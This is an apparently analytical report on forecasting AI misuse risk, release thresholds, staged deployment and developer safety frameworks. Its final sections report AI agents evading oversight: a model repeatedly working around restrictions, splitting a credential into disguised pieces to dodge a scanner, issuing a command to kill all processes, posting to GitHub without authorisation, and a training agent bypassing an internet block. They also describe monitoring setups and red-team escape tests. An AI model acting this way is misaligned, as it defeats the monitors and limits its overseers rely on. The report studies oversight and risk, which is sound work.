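Researchers can measure some links by experiment. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much language models help beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. About half, chosen at random, could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The rest had the internet but no language models.

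The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results from all five tasks in the trial, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that access to models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Other measures also suggested a modest benefit. People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, although both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

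This is a precise measurement by the standards of risk modelling, because both ends of the interval are within a factor of about two of the central estimate. But the harm formula uses the difference between s₁ and s₀, which is proportional to the ratio minus one. That quantity has a central estimate of 0.42 and an interval from −0.26 to 1.62. The extra risk could be nearly four times the central estimate, or the models could have made no difference or even lowered the risk.

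The result also applies only to certain attackers and models. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants worked on separate tasks instead of one continuous project. Someone with training might get more out of a model than a beginner, or might not need one. Developers have released much more capable models since the summer of 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

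The trial also tested expert judgement. In a companion survey, specialists and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting events) predicted that models would more than double the completion rate for the core tasks, from 12.0% in the internet group to 27.0% in the model group. The first figure was nearly twice the actual rate and the second about five times. This is only one case, but such judgements are rarely checked against results, and most of the numbers in the risk models that follow come from judgement.

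### Risk models for cyberattacks

SaferAI, a research organisation, has made the most detailed attempt so far to estimate every step in a chain. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Analysts choose a scenario, break it into factors and estimate each factor as it would be without AI. They then ask experts how the factors would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty.

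*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In each, the expected yearly damage is the product of the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. The chance of success is calculated by multiplying the probabilities that each stage of the attack works, given that the stage before it worked.

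Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the factors for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. For each factor, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their reasons and revised their answers. Each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates, which would have been impractical for all nine scenarios. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts.

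A Monte Carlo simulation combined the estimates. Each run picked an expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplied the values. The results of many runs give an estimate of how likely each level of damage is. Because all the values in a run came from the same expert, an expert who was pessimistic about every factor produced some very high results. The simulation therefore captured part of the correlation between factors that a simpler calculation would miss.

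The calculated risk was higher with the AI systems of late 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and lower in the other two. Murray and colleagues attribute the decreases partly to the simulated experts' belief that AI tools would slow skilled attackers down, and partly to a statistical side effect. The simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, and cutting off a long upper tail lowers the mean even if the typical value stays the same.

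The ransomware scenario had estimates from both human and simulated experts. Their probabilities differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Tolerable differences in each estimate can produce a large difference in the result, because the estimates are multiplied together. If all three quantities in the chain were 70% lower, their product would be 37 times lower. In the full model, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk was in places more than ten times higher than the simulated experts' estimate.

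Murray and colleagues recommend that nobody base decisions on their exact numbers yet. They published the numbers so that experts could see where they disagree. These models also can't directly use the forecasts from the earlier sections, because their scenarios assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system and include no factor for how often it refuses. An analyst could add this factor, but would then need to know how many requests an attacker makes and how easily the attacker could switch to a system that refuses less often.

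Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, identify further problems with risk models in general. Most models describe a fixed attack on a fixed defence, whereas real attackers and defenders respond to each other. A set of scenarios also covers only part of what could go wrong, so participants suggested that many results are in effect lower bounds on the total risk. That holds only if the estimates for those scenarios are not too high, and the biology survey shows that experts can overestimate.

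The most serious problem is that nobody can check the final probability, because there is no record of AI catastrophes to compare it with, as insurers compare their flood models with records of floods. Jackson and colleagues propose checking the parts of a risk model instead, for example by comparing its estimate of how much AI helps a novice with the result of a controlled trial. They also suggest testing how much the final probability changes when one input changes. This shows which guesses affect the result most, though a model whose result changes little can still be wrong.

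### Forecasts from experts and language models

Forecasters can also skip the chain and estimate the probability of the catastrophe directly. The Forecasting Research Institute does this with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which it surveyed in May and June 2026, and with a dashboard called the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which it launched that September.

AIRO puts the questions to four leading language models and reports their median answer. At launch, the models were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. The questions concern a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, and in the AI version AI must be the proximate cause. The institute describes the panel's questions as similar, so small differences between the two sets of figures may come from the wording.

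| Event and forecaster | Within 12 months | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-caused catastrophe, expert panel | – | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI-caused catastrophe, AIRO | 0.01% | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause, expert panel | – | – | 4.2% | 10% |
| Catastrophe from any cause, AIRO | 0.04% | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |

The AIRO figures imply that the risk will rise steeply. If it stayed at 0.01% a year, the total by the end of 2030 would be about 0.04%. For the total to reach 0.47%, the yearly risk after the first 12 months would have to average roughly 14 times as much. Each language model's probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 also rose under the assumption that the best score on a general index of AI capability six months later would be at the high end of that model's own forecast. For the group, the probability rose by a factor of 1.42.

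AIRO's biorisk forecasts cover human-caused epidemics at several levels of harm, counted in deaths or an equivalent amount of illness or economic damage. AIRO has similar forecasts for cyber incidents and incidents caused by misaligned AI. According to Murray and colleagues, Righetti and Halstead made a conditional forecast about biology, estimating how much the probability of an epidemic started by a lone terrorist would rise if AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza. Conditional forecasts are easier to connect with experiments, because a trial can test whether the condition holds.

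The institute trusts language models as forecasters mainly because of their record on ForecastBench, its own benchmark, where one model matched superforecasters in July 2026. According to Epoch AI, which tracks the results, the questions come from prediction markets and from databases of things like conflicts, economic statistics and share prices. The outcomes are unknown when the models answer, so the models can't have memorised them.

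This is good evidence about ordinary questions that resolve soon, but much weaker evidence about events with a probability of 0.47%. By the rule of three, showing that forecasts of 0.47% were too high would take about 640 independent questions with that forecast and no event in any of them. Forecasters can also do well on common events without being able to tell one chance in 200 from one in 2,000.

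The median of four answers may seem more reliable than it is. Two of the models are from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and all four have presumably learned from much of the same writing about AI risk, including earlier expert forecasts. Even so, their estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Jackson and colleagues point out a further circularity in asking AI systems to estimate the danger from AI. A deceptive system could distort its answer, and nobody could detect the distortion without a record of outcomes.

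### The objection that the numbers mean nothing

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on forecasts of human extinction from AI. They say a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic.

Forecasters can estimate a probability from past cases, as an insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Statisticians call such a group a reference class. Extinction by AI has no such class. People have proposed using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither is much evidence of whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. The blogger titotal adds, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, that a trend fitted to deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low probability of extinction,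 but would describe today's technology rather than the future systems people worry about.

Alternatively, the forecaster can reason from a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the chance that a large asteroid will hit the Earth because they understand how asteroids move. Nobody has a comparable theory of how societies and advanced AI will interact.

That leaves personal judgement, which people may reasonably trust if the forecaster has a good record. But a record on elections and share prices may not carry over to extinction, and nobody can build up a record on an event that happens at most once. Suppose an observer thinks the expert panel's 2% and AIRO's 6% for 2050 are equally likely to be right, and 2050 arrives without a catastrophe. The observer should then put the chance that the panel was right at 51%, having learned almost nothing in 24 years about which forecast was better.

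Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that putting a number on the probability of a catastrophe lends false authority to a guess. They also object on grounds of legitimacy, because a government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation they could accept, and a forecasters' estimate of, say, 6% doesn't provide one.

### Replies, and what survives

One reply is that a developer that releases a model, or a government that delays its release, relies on a judgement about whether the risk is small enough, even if it doesn't state a probability. Stating one at least lets others dispute it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments choose policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. A developer can similarly add safeguards that would be worthwhile even at the lowest estimate, but it still has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

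Another reply is to forecast earlier events that someone can score. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts for questions about intermediate events whose answers would be especially informative about AI risk, and linked them in a simple network of probabilities. If two people disagree about 2050, they may also disagree about something in 2028, and the outcome in 2028 can show whose reasoning predicts better. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) likewise ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack may happen. This approach only partly solves the problem, because a forecaster who is right about the intermediate steps could still be wrong about the last one.

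Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their objection to estimates of extinction risk used in public policy. They accept forecasting in general, and they allow that estimates of extinction risk may be useful to companies and other private decision makers. The demand for an explanation still applies about as strongly to a developer deciding on a release, even though the developer is a private decision maker, because most of the people at risk are not its customers or shareholders and have had no say in the release.

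How badly the objection damages a forecast depends on whether there are similar past cases and whether anyone can score the forecast in time to learn from it:

| Forecast | Similar past cases | When someone can score it |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour rate in ordinary use | Earlier models' rates | Within weeks of release |
| How much a model helps a novice | Earlier trials | At the end of a trial |
| Yearly damage from a common type of cyberattack | Many, with patchy records | After a year or two |
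| An AI-assisted attack that kills more than 50 people | Attacks without AI | After several such attacks |
| An AI-caused catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity | None | Never, in practice |

The objection is convincing for the last row. The expert panel and AIRO figures are a fair record of what informed people believe and what capable models estimate. They give some reason to take the danger seriously, but they can't support a decision that depends on whether the true figure is 0.3% or 3%. The objection has little force for the first two rows, because developers and researchers can check those forecasts and have begun to do so.

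Catastrophes as the laws define them fall in between. Murray and colleagues cite one estimate that cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so there is plenty of experience for judging how often an attack might cause a billion dollars of damage. There is much less experience of biological attacks. Murray and colleagues note that the absence of such attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the risk, but the limit is loose. By the rule of three, thirty years without an attack of a given size is compatible with a risk of up to 10% a year.

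Comparisons between safeguards can also be reliable when estimates of the absolute harm are not. Jackson and colleagues observe that two risk models may give widely different estimates of yearly damage and still show the same safeguard reducing it most. If a developer is choosing between two safeguards for the same model, N, s₁, s₀ and D are roughly the same for both, so they cancel when the developer divides one expected harm by the other. This leaves only the ratio of the two values of a, which the developer can estimate by testing. It could then know that one safeguard leaves a third as much risk as the other without knowing whether the difference is one death or 10,000. The cancellation fails if the safeguards stop different kinds of attacker, or if one of them just diverts attackers to another company's model.

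## What rule could turn a forecast into a release decision

Comparing two safeguards can show which leaves less risk, but not whether the better one is good enough. To decide that, a developer needs a limit on harm (premise 4) and a rule for comparing an uncertain forecast with that limit.

### Limits on risk and limits on ability

A risk threshold is a stated limit on the probability or expected amount of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives a template in which a model must not raise by more than Y percentage points the likelihood that cybercriminals cause X amount of damage. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to guide a beginner through making a biological weapon, at which a developer must add safeguards or stop.

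Whether a model crosses a risk threshold depends on attackers, their access to the model and society's defences, as well as on the model itself. Testers can check a capability threshold much more reliably because it depends only on the model. But the same capability can carry very different risks, depending on who can use the model and how often it refuses.

Koessler and colleagues recommend using a risk threshold and a capability threshold together. A company or regulator first sets a limit on risk, then uses a risk model to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, so testers only have to measure the AI's ability when a release approaches. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies mostly considered whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely it was to do so.

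Forecasts of rare behaviour matter when a release rule takes account of risk or of how well the safeguards work. They have no obvious use in a rule based only on the model's abilities.

A risk threshold also needs a defined scope. A limit on harm within 12 months would miss harm from a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. If the limit applies to each release separately, a company that releases ten models a year could cause ten times the harm the limit was meant to allow. The scope also includes the baseline for measuring harm. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer to count only the harm a model adds, but they warn that if the baseline includes rivals' expected models, each company could behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

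### The simplest rule

The simplest rule is to release a model only if the upper bound on its expected harm is no higher than the limit. If the forecast behaviour rate p̂ could be too low by a factor of k, the rule is

n × k × p̂ × h ≤ L,

where L is the limit and, as before, n is the number of queries and h the average harm per failure.

Suppose, for illustration, that the limit is 0.1 expected deaths a year, the developer expects 10 billion queries a year, and one in 10,000 instances of the dangerous behaviour leads to a death. The true rate of the behaviour can then be at most one in 10 million queries.

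If the forecast is accurate only to within a factor of ten, the forecast rate has to be ten times lower than that, at most one in 100 million. A forecast of one in 50 million would fail because, although the best estimate of harm would be 0.02 deaths a year, within the limit, the upper bound would be 0.2, twice the limit. The developer could pass by serving half as many queries or by adding a safeguard that halves the behaviour rate. It could also improve the forecast, since one accurate to within a factor of five would just pass. The rule gives developers a reason to improve their forecasts.

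This margin covers only the error in the behaviour rate. If h is also uncertain tenfold and the two errors are independent, the margin rises to about 26.

### How large the margin should be

"Accurate to within a factor of ten" needs a probability. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the true rate is between a tenth of the forecast and ten times the forecast, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If the forecast is at most a tenth of the limit, there is then at most a 2.5% chance that the true rate exceeds the limit.

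Whether 2.5% is low enough depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. If wrongly releasing a model is C times as bad as wrongly holding it back, the developer should release only when the chance of exceeding the limit is below 1/(1 + C). The margin follows from that chance:

| Cost of a wrong release, relative to a wrong delay | Highest acceptable chance of exceeding the limit | Margin |
|---|---|---|
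| Equal | 50% | none |
| 9 times | 10% | 4.5-fold |
| 39 times | 2.5% | 10-fold |
| 99 times | 1% | 15-fold |
| 999 times | 0.1% | 38-fold |

A tenfold margin is therefore right for someone who thinks a wrong release is 39 times as bad as a wrong delay. Koessler and colleagues suggest larger margins for harms that are more serious or harder to reverse.

The bell curve probably underestimates the chance of large errors, because the largest errors Jones and colleagues found were far bigger than it would predict. With errors like those, even a 38-fold margin would leave more than a 0.1% chance of exceeding the limit.

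Extra caution belongs in the margin, not in the forecast. If forecasters inflate their estimate and the developer then applies a margin, the release decision includes the same caution twice, and nobody can tell afterwards whether the forecast was accurate.

### When the people harmed gain nothing

A cost-benefit test would approve a release that brought users $1 billion in benefits and caused $100 million in expected damage to everyone else. People accept the risks of driving because they want to travel, but someone who dies in an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model or agreed to the risk.

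Regulators in other industries often deal with this by limiting the risk to any one person, whatever the total benefit. Koessler and colleagues report that many limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million per year. US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

But a limit designed for people who live near a factory works badly for a product that could harm anyone in the world. If a model raised everyone's annual risk of death by one in a million, it would kill about 8,000 people a year without breaking the limit for any individual. An AI developer would also need a limit on total harm. It could set a separate limit for people who don't use the model, with no allowance for the benefits to users.

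### When waiting is worthwhile

A developer can also wait and learn more, but the simple rule treats release as a yes-or-no choice. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being safe and a 10% chance of being dangerous. Releasing it is worth $200 million if it is safe and costs $1 billion if it is dangerous, so releasing it now is worth $80 million on average. If a three-month study could settle the question and the delay cost $20 million, waiting would be worth $160 million on average, because the developer would release the model only if it was safe.

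Waiting is worthwhile here if the delay costs less than $100 million. If the study would catch only half of dangerous models, the figure falls to $50 million. If no result could change the decision, waiting is a loss. A developer that postpones a release should therefore be able to name the study it is waiting for and the result that would lead it to cancel the release.

The argument for waiting is stronger when a release is irreversible. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one whose weights people have downloaded.

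### Releasing in stages

Some of the most useful information comes only from real use. A developer can collect it while limiting the harm by releasing the model in stages:

1. Serve a number of queries small enough that the expected harm is tolerable even if the forecast is too low by the full margin.
2. Grade the responses, measure the elicitation probabilities of the riskiest queries and update the estimate of the tail.
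3. Expand, hold or stop, according to limits set before the stage began.

The developer in the earlier example could begin with 500 million queries. It should see about 10 failures at the forecast rate of one in 50 million, about 50 at the highest rate the limit allows, and about 100 if the true rate is ten times the forecast. Those 100 failures would cause an expected 0.01 deaths.

The developer can expand if there are 36 failures or fewer, because the upper end of the exact 95% interval is then below 50. It should stop if there are more than 50, and hold at the same scale if the number is in between. With 10 failures, the upper end of the interval is one failure in 27 million queries. The developer could then serve all 10 billion queries a year within the limit, even though the original forecast had failed the test.

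A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless response in a million would add 500 false alarms to this count, so people would have to check the flagged responses.

For behaviours too rare to count, the developer has to extrapolate, and releasing the model in stages makes this safer. If each stage is ten times larger than the last, each forecast extrapolates over only one order of magnitude, and the developer can check it against the observed results before making the next one. If a forecast is badly wrong, that is a reason to widen the margin or stop.

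If users' behaviour changes so much that the developer has to judge each stage on its own traffic, the chance of at least one false all-clear grows with the number of stages. With a 5% chance at each of ten stages, it can reach 40%. To keep the total at 5%, the developer would have to allow only about 0.5% per stage, which raises the bound after a clean stage from 3/n to 5.3/n.

Early users can also differ from later ones. Jones and colleagues note that data from a beta test can partly correct for a mismatch between test and deployment queries, but not for changes over time. A stage limited to vetted customers provides little evidence about attackers, and a month-long stage can't reveal a harm that takes a year to appear. Staged release also doesn't help if a single failure would be a catastrophe, because that failure could happen in the first stage.

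### Numerical limits in aviation and nuclear power

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) advises makers of large aircraft on how to show that their systems are safe. A failure that could kill several people should have a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. For one that could kill or seriously injure a few passengers, the figure is one in 10 million.

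The one-in-a-billion figure comes from dividing an overall target. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the target for all of an aircraft's systems together was less than one accident per 10 million hours. The calculation assumes that about 100 different failures could cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of the total, or less than one per billion hours. An AI developer could divide a limit among dangerous behaviours in the same way.

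The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, says that for an average person near a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. The NRC's *Nuclear Reactor Risk* gives the same figure for cancer deaths.

Koessler and colleagues collected other examples:

| Activity | Limit |
|---|---|
| UK nuclear plants, death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
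| Dutch nuclear plants, accident killing 10 people | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| Dutch nuclear plants, accident killing 1,000 people | 1 in a billion a year |
| US rocket launches, three main hazards combined | 1 in 10,000 |

Under the Dutch rule, an accident that kills 100 times as many people must be 10,000 times less likely. The rule therefore allows 100 times fewer expected deaths from the larger accident, which reflects a particular aversion to disasters. Other countries have made different choices. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

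The British figures leave a range between unacceptable and broadly acceptable risk, where operators must reduce the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A middle range would suit uncertain AI forecasts, because a small change in an estimate would not switch the decision straight from yes to no. Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a threshold might instead require the company to notify its board, run further evaluations or get a regulator's permission.

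These industries have better evidence than AI developers. Aircraft makers can calculate the probability of a rare accident from the failure rates of parts, which they can often measure. The FAA treats an estimate within a factor of three of one in a billion as close enough, whereas Jones and colleagues' forecasts of worst-query risk were off by a factor of about 50 on average.

Even so, the FAA treats its numbers as guidelines and says that a quantitative analysis is generally not enough by itself. It also doesn't allow a design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however low the calculated probability. For complex software, manufacturers also use development assurance, a systematic check of the requirements, the design and the finished system for errors. The rule about single failures may be the easiest to apply to AI. A developer can try to arrange its safeguards so that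 one bad response can't cause a disaster by itself, although safeguards that share a weakness can fail together.

Nuclear regulators have also looked for a measure closer to what engineers can estimate. An advisory committee had recommended making the frequency of reactor core damage a fundamental goal, with a limit of one in 10,000 (NRC, 2000). Core damage comes before any deaths, much as a harmful answer comes before an attack. A limit on behaviour rates could play a similar role in AI, but analysts understand the path from core damage to deaths much better than the path from a harmful answer to an attack. In 1998, however, the NRC's commissioners told staff that a revised safety policy should not contain too many quantitative guidelines (NRC, 1999).

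### What the EU code requires

The EU's code of practice for advanced models has most parts of such a rule, but it sets no numerical limit. Companies that sign it must estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. They can give the estimate as a range of percentages and euros or as a word such as "moderate" or "critical".

To decide whether a risk is acceptable, a company normally defines measurable tiers, at least one of which the model has not reached. It must define these tiers by capability and may add propensities or risk estimates. A company could therefore follow the code without forecasting a behaviour rate.

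Forecasts have a clearer role in setting the safety margin, which the code also requires. The company must consider how its assessments could be wrong, and the code gives the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as an example of what to consider. A company whose earlier forecasts were ten times too low would find it hard to justify a twofold margin.

The company may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Until then, it must restrict, withhold or recall the model as necessary. The code's examples of safeguards include staged access, which widens as monitoring results come in. Before release, the company must justify its decision and its margin in a report to the EU's AI Office, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. A company using staged release could list its stopping rules in that report.

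### False precision

Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about false authority applies to this rule too. In the example, the forecast of p might come from thousands of tests while h, the harm per failure, is one expert's opinion, yet the rule multiplies the two. Koessler and colleagues regard unreliable estimates as the main argument against risk thresholds, which is why they want thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them.

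Using an upper bound answers part of the objection, because greater uncertainty makes it harder for a model to pass. But if h is uncertain by a factor of 1,000, almost no model could pass, and a developer would be tempted to choose a narrower range for h. In that case, it is more honest to set limits on things testers can measure, such as behaviour rates and capabilities, and to say that the link to harm is a judgement.

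### Forecasts that flatter the model

A developer can lower a model's forecast failure rate without making the model much safer. Suppose a model fails on one query in 10,000, and the developer trains it on the 100 failures from a million test queries. If the model learns to handle only those queries, it will have no failures on the same test but will still fail almost as often in use.

The same thing can happen even if no one intends to cheat. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of a model, all equally safe, and forecasts each one's behaviour rate to within a factor of ten. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the 20 forecasts will typically be about nine times too low. Choosing the version with the lowest forecast would use up nearly all of a tenfold margin.

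The remedy for both is to make the final forecast on queries that were not used to train or choose the model. An outside auditor can hold these queries and compare the results with the developer's own. The EU code gives outside tests some protection. Companies must give independent evaluators access to released models, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless a model qualifies as similarly safe to an established one. Companies may not train on these test runs without the evaluators' permission.

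### Choosing which behaviours to measure

A developer can also make a model look safe by leaving its worst behaviour off the list, defining it narrowly, or splitting a danger into categories. If each of ten categories gets the full limit, the total allowed harm is ten times higher. US regulators used to limit each of the three main hazards of rocket launches to 30 in a million. They replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which kept the total roughly the same.

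Before release, the developer would register its forecasts with an outside body, along with its list of behaviours, the grader's instructions, the source of the queries and the margin. Anyone could then see if the developer dropped a behaviour or changed a definition after the results came in. After release, an auditor could score the forecasts and use the errors to set the next margin. OpenAI's forecast for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 was about 21 times too low, so a tenfold margin would not have covered it.

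Registration can't reveal a behaviour that nobody thought to list. The EU code requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and names some risks that every company must assess. Scoring also can't show whether a forecast of one failure in 100 billion queries was right if the model answers only a billion.

Auditors need enough data to check the grading too. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires a company's report to include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation and any available reports from the outside evaluators involved. If the grader misjudged one response in ten, five samples would contain no mistakes 59% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and would have to if it wanted to check a claim about a rare behaviour.

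### Who sets the limit

The EU code leaves companies to define and justify what counts as acceptable risk, so a company that wants to release a model also chooses the standard it must meet. Setting the limit before testing at least stops the company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But a fixed limit also increases the temptation to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the estimate among separate assessors so that no single assessor controls the result. For a biological attack, one might estimate the risk at the planning stage and another the risk at the release of the weapon.

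They argue that regulators should ideally set the limits, because regulators have more legitimacy than companies and less to gain from a release. Regulators would still depend on companies for information about what models can do and how people use them, while governments hold the intelligence about potential attackers. It would be sensible for regulators to set the limits, companies to make the forecasts, and auditors with access to both kinds of information to check those forecasts.

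## How developers weigh a release against its risks

Premise 5 is that developers act on an unfavourable forecast, even when that means delaying, restricting or cancelling a release. OpenAI did all three in 2026, and both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training. But they acted mostly on incidents and test results, and forecast behaviour rates were at most a secondary factor.

### What triggers action

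OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the policy it applies before a release, sets two levels of capability, High and Critical, for the dangers it tracks. OpenAI must have "sufficiently minimized" the risks of a model that reaches High before deploying it. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

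These levels describe what a model can do. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the wording for two of them, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. In AI research, it reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career assistant. In cybersecurity, OpenAI rates a model Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given a general goal.

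How often a model misbehaves does not determine whether it triggers OpenAI's framework. The probability of misbehaviour could still matter at the next step, when OpenAI judges whether its safeguards are sufficient, but the framework sets no numerical threshold for that judgement.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have used similar language. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes Anthropic's requirement to make a case that it has reduced the risks from misaligned models "to acceptable levels". When a model reaches an "alert threshold", Google DeepMind develops a response plan, which internal safety councils review. Neither passage includes a probability.

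OpenAI has a separate policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for complying with California's frontier AI law and the EU's AI Act. This kind of document is more likely to include a probability, because the EU code requires companies to estimate one for each systemic risk. However, the code's tiers are also normally levels of capability.

### Anthropic's change of policy on pausing

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the policies it compared provided for halting development and deployment if the developer's safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its pledge to pause in those circumstances. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

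A serious argument for this change is that if a careful company stops and its less careful rivals continue, the world may get equally dangerous models from developers with weaker safeguards. But when two companies are level, neither has a significant lead, so neither would pause under such a policy, even if both would prefer that everyone did. Such a rule also can't be written as a fixed limit on harm, because the same forecast of harm could lead to a pause one month and a release the next if a rival had caught up in between.

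Anthropic later reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The company can evidently still pause work without the pledge, but outsiders have less reason to expect it to.

### An internal model withdrawn and restored

OpenAI withdrew a long-horizon model from internal use because it had observed the model repeatedly working around its restrictions. By July 2026 OpenAI had restored limited access. Before doing so, it turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews whole tasks, because checks on single actions had proved inadequate. In one case the model had split a security credential into two disguised pieces so that a scanner wouldn't recognise it.

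OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. That judgement is debatable, since one missed action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, and it failed only because it timed out.

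OpenAI gave no failure rate, and a small replay can't provide a useful one. Even if 50 replays had contained no missed serious action, the safeguards could still miss up to 6% of serious actions, by the rule of three. OpenAI also replayed the same failures it had used to design the safeguards, so the miss rate on new kinds of failure could be higher. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger thezvi makes the related objection that a developer is "sitting on a time bomb" if it keeps patching the latest problem.

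OpenAI's better evidence came from actual use. It reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it began restoring access, and said that improvements on the incident-based tests had led to safer behaviour in practice. Restoring access this way resembles the staged release in the previous section, except that OpenAI published no limits that would decide when to expand access or stop.

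Withdrawing the model reduced OpenAI's internal productivity, though OpenAI didn't say by how much or how long the model was unavailable. Transformer quotes an employee as saying that OpenAI had given up "internal acceleration" by taking down "a well loved system". OpenAI publicly disclosed the model's unauthorised post to GitHub at least ten weeks after it happened.

### Two pauses in training

OpenAI's first training pause followed the Hugging Face breach. The company reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had halted reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. It held back its largest planned run for longer, until 28 August. Its main reasons were the breach and early evidence that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might have Critical cyber capabilities.

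Much of the work went into monitoring because OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026), had learned of the breach only a week after it happened. Detectors now inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computation it monitors. If a flag suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, or they are supposed to pause the activity.

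The second pause tested this system and showed that a developer can be slow to act on a clear trigger. On 20 September an agent in training got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. The monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If the alert was of the most serious kind, that was five times as long as the rule allowed.

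OpenAI then stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Before resuming on 1 October, 11 days later, it cut off internet access during training and had teams of agents try to break out of its systems. The agents found several ways to escape, which OpenAI fixed. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said it had found no easy way for agents to get online while hiding their actions from its monitors.

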